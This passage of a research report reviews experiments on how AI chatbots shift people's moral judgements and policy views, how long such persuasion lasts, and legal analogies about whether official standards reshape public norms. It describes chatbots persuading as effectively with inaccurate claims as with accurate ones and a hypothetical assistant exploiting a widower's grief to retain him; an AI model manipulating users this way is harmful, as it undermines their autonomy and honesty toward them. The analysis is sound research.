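Ratings rose by about 1.3 points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by about half a point when it argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues report large effect sizes for these immediate shifts, with d = 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency. Dividing the same changes by the average spread of the ratings, a common way to calculate d, gives about 0.95 and 0.58. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up.

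A more serious problem with the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, pushing high ratings down and low ratings up. The results would look the same if five minutes of thinking about a scene made people less extreme, whatever the chatbot said. A neutral chat about pets cannot rule this out, but a chatbot that discussed the scene without taking a side could have, as could one that pushed some high ratings higher.

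Ratings can drift towards the middle by chance when people answer twice. The researchers checked for this by looking at control scenes initially rated above 5. Ratings of these scenes had not moved just after the chat, so chance drift does not explain the immediate effect. But they fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were, so the gap between the two narrowed. Some influence probably lasted, but less than a comparison with the original ratings suggests.

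The conversations had little consistent effect on the punishment people wanted. A small overall shift immediately afterwards had disappeared by the follow-up. People could therefore come to see an act as less wrong while still wanting the same penalty for it, and that difference would matter to a regulator.

### How process dissociation separates two moral inclinations

The other study from April 2026 tests whether people become more deontological (judging by rules, such as the rule against harming others) or more utilitarian (judging by total consequences), which is a more general change than a new opinion about a particular scene. Researchers often measure this by counting how often people accept harming one person for a greater good. But people may accept harm because they care a great deal about the outcome or because harming someone does not trouble them much, and the count cannot distinguish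 these reasons.

Process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, uses two kinds of dilemma to separate judgements based on consequences from judgements based on a rule against harm. In an incongruent dilemma, the rule and the consequences conflict. For example, pushing a man out of an overloaded lifeboat might save everybody else's life. In a congruent dilemma, they agree, because the harm achieves too little to justify it. For example, pushing the man out might only keep the others dry. Somebody who judges by consequences accepts the harm in the first case and rejects it in the second, while somebody who judges by the rule rejects it in both.

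Let U be the probability that consequences decide a person's answer, and D the probability that the rule against harm decides it when consequences do not. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm. Then

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

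D = P(reject, incongruent)/(1 − U).

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten dilemmas of each kind, and each rejects the harm in four incongruent ones. They would seem equally utilitarian if we only counted those answers. But Anna rejects the harm in all ten congruent dilemmas, so her U is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and her D is 0.4/0.4 = 1. Ben rejects it in only five, so his U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.44. Anna cares about both consequences and rules, whereas Ben often accepts harm that does no good.

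The formula for D is undefined when U is 1, because it divides by zero. It also assumes that people believe the dilemma as written. Someone who refuses to push the man because they doubt it would save the boat will seem to be following a rule.

### Chatbots with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles and another utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a new answer after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they answered all 20 alone again. The table shows their average scores. The scale is centred near zero, and scores typically spread by about 1.

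| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and had no statistically significant effect on the other. After two weeks, about 72 per cent of the deontological shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian shift remained. The difference between the two groups shrank from d = 0.90 to 0.53 for the deontological inclination and from 0.98 to 0.73 for the utilitarian one.

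This is better evidence than the Hong Kong study, because the direction of influence was assigned at random. A general tendency to moderate one's views could not have moved the two groups apart. But the researchers later tested participants on the same dilemmas they had discussed, and participants may have remembered some of their answers. Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the principles. Using new dilemmas at the last stage would have tested that more directly.

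Their second study partly addressed this by measuring views on policies the chatbots had not discussed. It assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot, or a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised only utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the use of torture on terrorists.

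Participants with a stronger deontological inclination supported nearly all the policies less, whichever political side usually favours them. The estimated effect on agreement was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted lower support because they expected people who want to avoid breaking a moral rule to find it safer to leave existing policy alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. However, these are "indirect effects", estimates of how much the chatbot influenced policy views through the measured inclination. They depend on a statistical model of what causes what, and can appear even when overall support barely differs between groups. The second study also had no follow-up, so it can't show how long the effect on policy views lasts.

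Neither study from April 2026 directly shows whether participants noticed that the chatbots were influencing them. Lyu and colleagues report no measure of this. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware because participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, but people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it. The older experiments are more informative on this question because researchers asked participants about the slant or its effect on them.

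### How quickly the influence fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how strong AI persuasion has become and how long it lasts. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and several leading models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a non-political subject, AI moved agreement by about 14 points out of 100. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by about 8, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

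The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. If accuracy adds little to persuasion, the assistant with a proof that it never lies could meet its definition perfectly and remain a powerful persuader.

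In the last experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who rated their policy attitudes a second time, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how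 much they gave.

If an effect shrinks by a constant proportion each month and falls from 12.9 to 1.9 in ten months, it halves about every 3.6 months. About 92 per cent of it would remain after two weeks, so it would look stable at a two-week follow-up even though most of it would be gone within a year. The shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured over two weeks faded faster than this, although forgetting often slows with time. Moral inclinations may also behave differently from views on policy, and nobody has tracked them for ten months.

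People who use an assistant every day have many conversations with it. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, and each effect fades at the rate just calculated. If every new conversation added its full effect to what was left from earlier ones, the total would build up to nearly six times the effect of a single conversation. If later conversations only restored what had faded, the total would never exceed the effect of one. For most issues, the total must be well below the upper figure, because a shift that large would not fit on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work. So far, no experiment supports or contradicts the earlier simulations' assumption that an assistant's influence never weakens.

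### What people infer from refusals and from compliance

An AI system can express a moral standard without stating it, because people may infer that a request is wrong if the system refuses it and acceptable if the system complies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral judgements that reflect the values in a system. There is little research on whether users adopt these judgements. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, notes that most work treats refusal as a desirable technical outcome and that researchers have paid little attention to how people interpret it.

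Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to potentially harmful questions. Participants imagined having a motive for each question, and everyone was given both harmless and malicious motives. For example, they might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or jokes to offend people with. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. The imagined motive made almost no difference to how well participants thought the model had handled the ethics of the request. These judgements depended most on whether the reply matched what participants expected the model to do. Participants preferred full compliance even when their imagined motive was malicious.

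If expectations shape ethical ratings this strongly, an assistant that led people to expect certain conduct could also lead them to approve of it. But Zheng and colleagues collected the ratings immediately and did not vary people's expectations over time. They also asked about the model's behaviour rather than whether the request itself was wrong, so their results do not show that refusals teach people a standard.

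Robotics offers a closer parallel to an assistant that never argues. Suppose somebody tells a robot to smash a colleague's laptop, and the robot asks which laptop they mean. The question implies that the robot is willing to smash one. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) reports that in earlier experiments, robots that asked people to clarify an immoral request weakened people's sense of the norm against it, or their readiness to apply it. The robots offered no opinion or argument. These were short laboratory experiments with robots, and the paper limits its claim to the settings studied.

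### From arguing for a view to acting within a definition

The results carry over most directly when a user asks an assistant for a moral verdict. The widower's daughter might show a second assistant the conversation about his late wife's birthday and ask whether it was manipulative. If that assistant relies on the narrow definition, it will answer no. That answer is moral advice, and the second trolley experiment suggests that a bare "no" could influence her as much as a reasoned one. A proof about the first assistant's conduct does not prevent this. How often people ask such questions therefore matters, and a developer could reduce the influence by having the assistant decline to give verdicts about its own definition.

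The writing experiment suggests that an assistant could also change people's moral judgements through the text it helps them write. An employee drafting messages to departing customers might accept an assistant's suggestions, some of which appeal truthfully to loneliness. He would then be making such appeals himself, although nobody had told him they were acceptable. His opinion of them might shift, as opinions did among people who wrote about social media with GPT-3. But GPT-3's suggestions expressed an opinion about social media, whereas the assistant's would contain only the appeals, with no opinion on whether they are acceptable.

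The evidence is weaker for the widower, because people in the moral experiments judged what somebody else, such as a manager, a teacher or a bystander on a bridge, had done or should do. The assistant's treatment affects him directly, and he may resent it or find at the end of the month that he cannot afford the subscription. The experiments left out this kind of personal experience. In the simulations, it kept public norms from reaching the built-in definition of harm.

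The researchers also chose cases on which people could probably be persuaded. Teng and colleagues picked scenes that an earlier sample had rated near the middle of the scale, and the trolley problem is famously hard. But most people may think it plainly wrong to use a dead wife's birthday to keep a customer. Ikeda also found that advice had little effect on decisions rooted in negative emotion, which suggests that someone disgusted by such an appeal would be hard to persuade.

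Like a verified system, the deontological chatbot applies a rule whatever the benefits of breaking it. If watching a system follow rules were enough to make people more deontological, and if this made them warier of new policies, users might also become reluctant to replace its definition of harm. But the chatbot defended its principles in thousands of exchanges, and nobody has tested whether a system that follows a rule without defending it has the same effect.

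### Why a change in individuals is not yet a change in public norms

Participants in the chatbot experiments gave their own judgements, not their estimates of what other people would accept. Someone who has become more lenient about appeals to loneliness may still assume that everybody else disapproves, and so keep quiet and avoid making such appeals. In earlier studies of common behaviour, people did nearly the opposite, revising their beliefs about what others approve of but not their own views. For public norms to shift, people must both change their own views and notice that others have changed theirs, and no chatbot experiment has yet measured the two together.

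The April studies pushed different people, or different judgements by the same person, in opposite directions. If assistants in everyday use did the same, many of their effects would cancel out across the population. A single harm definition in every assistant would push everyone the same way, so a small effect on each person could add up to a noticeable shift. Whether the shift lasted would depend on continued use and on the effect of repeated conversations, which is still unknown.

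The effect in everyday life could be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest. Participants went home to friends and relatives who had not talked to the chatbot, and whose unchanged views may have helped to weaken its influence over time. If everyone used the same assistant, friends and relatives would counteract its influence less. But the participants were paid volunteers who gave a chatbot their full attention, while people outside a study can ignore it, argue with it or ask someone else.

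A randomised experiment can also miss part of a system's influence, because it compares people who used the system with people who did not. If an assistant changed advertising, workplace habits and the complaints that regulators hear, it would affect both groups, and the comparison would not detect the change they shared. Detecting that change requires comparisons between whole communities or over longer periods, and the closest existing evidence of that kind concerns laws and official standards rather than chatbots.

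## Do public expectations follow official standards, or resist them?

American law on police searches contains a loop much like the one a widely used definition of harm could create. Courts decide what counts as a search partly by asking how much privacy people reasonably expect, and people may expect only as much as the courts have allowed them. Lawyers worried about this loop for decades before anyone measured it. For *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) surveyed the public before and after a landmark ruling. Expectations moved slightly towards the ruling but were back where they started a year later.

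### A legal test that can justify itself

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches but does not define a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that FBI agents had carried out a search by using a listening device attached to the outside of a public telephone booth, even though no agent entered the booth. Courts later adopted a test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion, under which police carry out a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that the person actually has and that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. Police need a warrant for a search unless an exception applies.

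In 1979 Richard Posner, soon to become a federal judge, called it circular to base privacy rights on what people expect, because their expectations "will depend on what the legal rule is". Judge George MacKinnon had made the same complaint two years earlier, and Judge Alex Kozinski later warned of a "downward ratchet of privacy expectations". In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that police would from now on enter homes without warrants. People might stop expecting privacy at home, and the police could then argue that they were invading nobody's expectations. In such a case, the Court said, judges should ask what privacy people ought to have. According to Privacy SOS, Judge Richard Leon was ready to apply this exception in *Klayman*, a case about the government's collection of telephone records, if he had found that the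 plaintiffs expected no privacy in their records.

Kugler and Strahilevitz use the term "attitudinal circularity" for the worry that court rulings shape the public expectations that courts later rely on. Entrenchment would be the same process with a definition of harm in place of a ruling. The public might adjust as soon as a decision makes the news (the strong version) or over decades, through police conduct and popular culture (the weak version). Kugler and Strahilevitz separate this worry from a narrower one about legal reasoning, that courts would argue in a circle if they cited only their own decisions to show what people may expect. To avoid that, the Supreme Court said in 1978 that courts should look elsewhere, for example to property law or shared social understandings. But relying on social understandings is still circular if rulings have shaped them too.

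The law relies on public opinion less than the *Katz* test suggests. Judges usually guess what people expect, and sometimes ignore it. Vitiello (2018) argues that the judges in the *Katz* majority almost certainly did not mean to ask what ordinary people believe. Since *United States v. Jones* (2012), courts have also applied a separate property test, which, according to *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025), depends on whether officers physically intruded. Public expectations don't affect whether an intrusion occurred, so the property test gives the law a fixed reference outside opinion, as injuries did in the simulations.

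### What people expected before and after Riley

In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Lower courts had often allowed such searches, just as they allowed officers to look through an arrested person's wallet or address book. The ruling was clear, surprising and unanimous, and it led the evening news on two of the three main networks, so it was as likely as any search decision to change public expectations.

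Kugler and Strahilevitz timed their first survey for two weeks before the ruling. They asked Americans to imagine an arrest and consider eight ways of searching the person's phone and eight ordinary searches, such as opening packages in the car. New samples answered the same questions one week, one year and two years after the ruling, bringing the total to about 4,100 people.

| Survey | Expected privacy for phones (1 to 5) | Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | Expected privacy in other searches (1 to 5) |
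|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 2.79 | 66% | 2.31 |
| One week after | 3.00 | 72% | 2.41 |
| One year after | 2.74 | 66% | 2.34 |
| Two years after | 2.78 | 65% | 2.40 |

The initial rise came from the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the ruling. Their average for phones was 3.19. Everyone else averaged 2.88, which was not clearly different from the level before the decision. The rise did not spread to related questions, such as whether police may track a car by satellite, although lawyers thought the ruling had large consequences for those too. A year later, only 21 per cent said they had heard of the ruling, and they expected no more privacy than anyone else.

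At the end of each later survey, the researchers told people what the Court had decided and asked about phones again. Among those who had not known, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, an increase four times as large as the one the real ruling produced in its first week. Experiments that present people with a standard and immediately measure their views, including most of the chatbot experiments, may therefore overstate the standard's effect outside the laboratory, where many people never hear of it and others forget it.

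By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the surveys could still have missed a permanent rise of about 0.1 points, half the size of the rise in the first week. A change that small would hardly matter by itself. It would add up if it happened again every two years, but a single ruling gives no reason to expect that.

The direction of the ruling is a more serious limit. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and they already thought that two-thirds of the phone searches needed a warrant. The narrow definition of manipulation instead permits treatment that most people object to. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that a ruling for the police would have left more room for opinion to move. They assume that the public would respond in much the same way, but they had no such case to study.

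Some of their other results are less reassuring than the main one. Between 2014 and 2016, people came to see less invasion of privacy in police remotely switching on a laptop's camera (from 4.03 to 3.75 on the five-point scale) and in facial recognition at sports events (from 2.67 to 2.47). *Riley* cannot explain this, since the ruling favoured privacy and the change did not appear in the week after it. The surveys do not identify the cause, but growing familiarity with cameras is one possibility. A gradual shift of that kind would resemble entrenchment more closely than a response to a court ruling would.

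### Six ways round the circle

Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) argue in *Katz's Imperfect Circle* that critics have both understated and overstated the problem of circularity. They distinguish six elements of it, most of which have a fairly close equivalent for a harm definition.

| Element in search law | Equivalent for a harm definition |
|---|---|
| Judges mistake their own expectations for society's | Developers assume that users share their idea of manipulation |
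| Rulings shape the expectations that later rulings cite | The definition shapes the judgements by which people later assess it |
| Governments lower expectations by intruding more | Firms appeal to loneliness so often that people stop objecting |
| Governments exploit groups that already expect little privacy | Firms target people who are used to poor treatment |
| Rulings discourage police from developing new methods | A ban keeps developers from trying conduct that users might welcome |
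| Rulings keep police from using technology that has become common | A ban outlasts the public's objection to the conduct |

Judges may well make the first of these errors, which a survey of public opinion can correct. *Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy* reports a survey experiment with 1,200 people and notes that judges tend to be older, richer and better educated than the public, while police disproportionately target the young and minorities. The developers who write a harm definition may differ from its users in similar ways.

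The figures here come from a January 2024 conference presentation by Jacobi and Jaeger, whose two studies were still in progress. They recruited 118 American adults from an online marketplace for small tasks. In the survey, participants rated the intrusiveness of 20 police practices from 0 to 100. Fifteen of the practices came from a survey Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher published in 1993, and the law on them had barely changed since.

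The new ratings followed the old ones closely (a correlation of 0.77) and had no clear relationship with what the Supreme Court allows (−0.28, which could easily be chance with only fifteen practices). People had also become less tolerant of the practices, whose average rating rose from about 59 to 69. The rating for police reading someone's bank records rose from 72 to 86, although the Supreme Court had held in 1976 that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. In this case, the weak version of circularity apparently did not hold, even after nearly half a century.

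The exception was police questioning someone on a public pavement for ten minutes, whose rating fell from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that the public may have followed the law on street stops or got used to them, but their data cannot separate these explanations. Street questioning is also among the most visible practices on the list. One item in fifteen is weak evidence, particularly since the 1993 participants came from a different population, but it fits the idea that people adjust only to the practices they see.

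In the second study, an experiment, the same participants read about eight cases in which police obtained information stored by a new technology. They also read that 23, 51, 74 or 89 per cent of people believed there was a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. Those who read that a majority believed this reported a stronger expectation of privacy than those who read that a minority did. The size of the majority made no detectable difference.

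*Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* reports a similar pattern for other beliefs. Participants' ratings of how likely a belief was to be true rose by about 5 points after they saw that it was more widespread than they had expected, but by only half a point when the data matched their expectations.

These results do not quite contradict the earlier finding that people can learn that a bad behaviour is common without judging it less harshly. Jacobi and Jaeger told participants what other people think, whereas participants in the earlier experiments learned what other people do. A "reasonable expectation of privacy" is also partly a claim about society, so people could sensibly change their answer after learning what society believes, even if their own feelings about the search stayed the same.

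This suggests that a harm definition could gain support because people hear that others accept it, regardless of anyone's experience of the assistant. Suppose a developer commissions a survey, finds that 51 per cent of people accept its definition of manipulation, and advertises the result. Some of the other 49 per cent may then accept it too, and the next survey would find a larger majority. Whether the added support would last is unknown, because the experiment measured answers in a single sitting.

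People's judgements about privacy may resist court rulings because they depend on facts that rulings don't change. In two studies with 425 and 120 Americans, Klitgaard and Fessler (2026) found that people judged privacy by whether somebody had acquired information on purpose, how far it had spread, and where the people involved stood in a social network. A court can change who may lawfully read a message, but it can't change whether the reader is a stranger. If judgements about manipulation also depend on whether the speaker is exploiting a weakness, they will keep conflicting with a definition limited to falsehoods and omissions.

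### What people think and what they think others think

Rulings may have more effect on what people believe others approve of, which the surveys around *Riley* did not ask about. Tankard and Paluck (2017) measured these perceived norms separately from personal attitudes in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*.

Before the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, participants in an experiment read that the Court was either likely or unlikely to legalise such marriages nationwide. The experiment involved more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who expected legalisation thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

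The researchers then followed 1,063 people through five surveys before and after the real decision. Perceived support rose after the ruling, but personal attitudes did not reliably change. A separate set of data, in which different people answered at different times, showed the same pattern, as Tankard and Paluck also report. The rise in perceived support appeared among both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*

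In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard argues that a person's opinion is harder to change than their belief about what the public thinks, because the opinion is tied to more of their other views, such as religious ones. A ruling can therefore change what someone believes about the public, and so whether they speak up, without changing their own opinion.

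But a ruling affects perceived norms partly through the public's reaction to it, which can shift those norms away from the ruling. In 2022 the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion, against the views of most Americans. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the decision leaked, after the leak, and days after the official announcement. Once the ruling was official, people's estimates of other Americans' support for legal abortion were slightly higher than before the ruling, by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points, while their own opinions on abortion barely changed. Clark and colleagues suggest that people learned where the public stood from news and social media, which were full of polls contradicting the Court.

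People did move towards the Court on two narrower questions. After the leak, the share who thought it should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision protecting abortion, rose by 3.0 percentage points among people surveyed repeatedly and by 6.4 in separate samples, mainly because of Republicans. After the ruling, which concerned a law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, the average answer to the question of what week a fetus is "viable, that is, a human life" fell from just above 15 weeks to just below.

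The second change is small, between 0.7 and 1.0 weeks, the survey question combined two ideas, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted. Even so, it may be the closest this research comes to showing a harm definition changing a concept. People kept their opinion on whether abortion should be legal, but their idea of where a line falls moved towards a number in the law. There was no clear difference between the parties, although Democrats' belief in the Court's legitimacy had dropped by about 11 points. If an exact line can shift the views of people who distrust whoever set it, public anger at a developer would not fully protect the public from the developer's definition.

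### When people push back

Official standards can also provoke resistance. Psychologists call the urge to recover a restricted freedom "reactance", and Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. In a well-known example, Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, while shops in Tampa still sold them. Michael Mazis and colleagues reported in 1973 that people in Miami rated these detergents as more effective than people in Tampa did. The study compared only two cities, but its advantage is that the ban affected people every time they did their laundry.

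Evidence on rights is mixed. Thirty-four states followed Massachusetts in legalising same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court did so nationally in 2015, and anti-gay bias fell more sharply in the states that passed their own laws, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* In some of the other states, attitudes worsened after the national ruling. Courthouse News quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may react against a law they perceive as "imposed upon the local culture". The states without their own laws also differed from the rest in many other ways, so the timing of legalisation may not explain the whole difference in attitudes.

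Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowans before and after a state court legalised same-sex marriage, and found that some changed their own attitudes towards it. But Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, finds that news of the American ruling made Israelis more hostile to homosexuality, even though it had no force in Israel. He calls this anticipatory backlash, a reaction to a change people feared might come.

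An average can also obscure divisions between groups. Five days after *Riley*, the Supreme Court let a religious employer leave contraception out of its staff's health insurance. Kugler and Strahilevitz found that liberals and conservatives were further apart on the question a day later, but that the gap had returned to its earlier size by the following year. They also describe the political scientist Joseph Ura's theory that the public at first turns against the direction of the Court's rulings, then follows it over the long run. After *Riley*, opinion instead moved briefly towards the ruling and then back. If Ura is right about other subjects, an early backlash against a harm definition would be poor evidence that people will still reject it in twenty years.

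Reactance should depend on whether the definition takes away a freedom that people can identify. A user whose assistant refuses to tell a harmless white lie has lost such a freedom, and may want it more as a result. The widower loses no freedom when the assistant mentions his wife's birthday. He may well be angry about how he was treated, but people who have not been treated that way may feel nothing. A definition's bans are therefore more likely to provoke reactance than the harms it omits, and entrenchment concerns those omissions at least as much as the bans.

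### When clear cases become rare

People can also move away from a fixed definition without resenting it, because their own idea of harm expands. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Some participants saw blue dots gradually become rare, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to be consistent.

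The researchers then tested less trivial judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When participants reviewed research proposals and unethical ones became rare, they began to reject proposals they would previously have considered harmless. People seemed to judge each case partly by comparison with what they had recently seen.

These experiments support the earlier suggestion that, once a proof has eliminated lies, people may begin to count truthful appeals to loneliness as manipulation. They would then move away from the definition because the system complied with it. But the same study found that people counted fewer shades as blue when blue dots became more common. If assistants made such appeals constantly, the cruder ones could make the subtler ones look innocent. What people call manipulation would depend on everything they encounter,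 including how other companies and people treat them.

Radiologists and baggage inspectors typically become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. In cancer screening and baggage checks, targets turn up well under 1 per cent of the time, according to a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* contrasts this reluctance with Levari's result and notes that whether rarity makes people more or less willing to report a target can depend on whether they learn after each answer if they were right. In general, this feedback makes people more reluctant, and without it the category expands.

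In ordinary life, people have no authoritative way to check whether they have been manipulated. A widely trusted definition might provide one. If users could ask whether an exchange had been manipulative, and the system always answered according to the proof, each "no" would be like being told they had raised a false alarm. The widening that Levari observed might then stop or reverse. This is an extrapolation from experiments with dots and blood cells, where the feedback is correct by construction, whereas an answer based on a narrow definition of manipulation would be correct only relative to that definition.

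Over longer periods, several concepts of harm do seem to have widened. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the expansion of ideas such as bullying, trauma and prejudice to cover new kinds of cases (horizontal creep) and milder ones (vertical creep). *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* observes that Western societies pay increasing attention to harm although life in them appears to be getting safer. Some people see this as moral progress and others as growing oversensitivity.

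*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* reviews evidence from large collections of text. In about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, words such as "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" became more frequent. Some of the concepts also broadened, with "addiction" becoming less closely associated with drugs and more with behaviour such as gaming. In books published between 1900 and 2007, moral language about harm rose steeply from around 1980, while language about four other areas of morality did not. These texts record only what authors wrote, and psychologists may have widened their terms for professional reasons before the public did. The texts also do not show that a decline in serious harm caused the widening.

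If concept creep extends to manipulation, a fixed definition will look narrower every year. People could grow more critical of it even as the assistant made them more tolerant, and a survey would measure only the net effect.

### What resistance does to the model

The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues assumed that the assistant always pulls opinion toward its own position. In the earlier example, with the definition at 0, the public and its environment at 1, an AI influence (α) of 0.1 and a learning weight of 0.05, the public settled at 0.33. The calculations below, which are original to this report, use the same equations to show what resistance would do.

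Reactance makes α negative. At α = −0.02, the public settles at 0.05/(0.05 − 0.02) = 1.67, which is stricter than where it began. If α is −0.05 or lower, repulsion is at least as strong as learning, and the public keeps moving away from the definition indefinitely. This is absurd as a forecast because real people cannot grow stricter without limit, but it shows that learning from experience limits a backlash as well as a drift towards the definition.

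Suppose half the public has α = 0.1, the other half has α = −0.02, and the two halves have no contact. One half settles at 0.33 and the other at 1.67, so the average is still 1, where the public started. A survey that reported only the average would therefore show no change, even though the assistant had divided the public.

The sign of α matters most when institutions simply follow opinion. Even a slight tendency to imitate the assistant (positive α) then brings the public all the way to the definition in the long run, while even a slight tendency to resent it (negative α) drives the public away. With α = −0.01 and institutions adjusting at a rate of 0.01, the distance between the public and the definition eventually doubles about every 360 steps.

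Concept creep calls for a different change to the equations. People may still imitate the assistant while their idea of manipulation widens for some other reason, which a constant upward push c can represent:

change in V = α(0 − V) + 0.05(E − V) + c.

When V and E both start at 1, the public initially moves away from the definition if c is greater than α. If c is smaller, the public moves towards the definition but stops short of it. Where institutions follow opinion, V and E both settle at c/α, so a push of c = 0.03 against the usual influence of α = 0.1 leaves them at 0.3 instead of 0. They stay there only if the push continues. Levari's participants widened their category as blue dots became rarer. If this widening stops once clear violations are as rare as they can get, the public resumes moving towards the definition.

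No study gives values for these numbers. Evidence from court rulings suggests that a change in the law can push different people in different directions and that its effect often fades. In the model, however, α is the same for everyone and permanent.

### A ruling in the news and a system in daily use

People usually hear about a court ruling once, in the news, whereas an assistant applies its definition of harm every time someone uses it. *Riley* resembles a single exposure whose effect fades, so it cannot show what repeated exposure would do. If its effect had faded as fast as the effects of political conversations with AI, halving every 3.6 months, the rise of 0.21 points would have shrunk to 0.02 within a year, too little for the surveys to detect. Repeated encounters with an assistant's definition would keep renewing its effect, provided that repetition works at all.

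Kugler and Strahilevitz concede that the public might adjust after noticing new police behaviour, even if it had ignored the ruling behind it, but they doubt that this happens often, because most searches are invisible to most people. This makes their result less applicable to AI assistants, whose behaviour users can see. People may still object to police reading bank records because they never see it happen and so cannot get used to it. Their counterexample is the Miranda warning, in which police tell suspects about their right to silence and to a lawyer, and which the public knows from television dramas. But the warning protects suspects, so its familiarity is weak evidence that people would get used to an intrusion they saw just as often.

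Daily use also gives people more to object to. Most Americans have no personal experience of a phone search after an arrest, so their expectations about one have little to do with their own lives. The widower has had an assistant use his wife's birthday against him. If such experiences are the main influence on his expectations, frequent use could strengthen his resistance, whereas somebody who sees only that everyone uses the product might become more tolerant of it. Court rulings can't be used to compare these effects because they seldom involve both at once.

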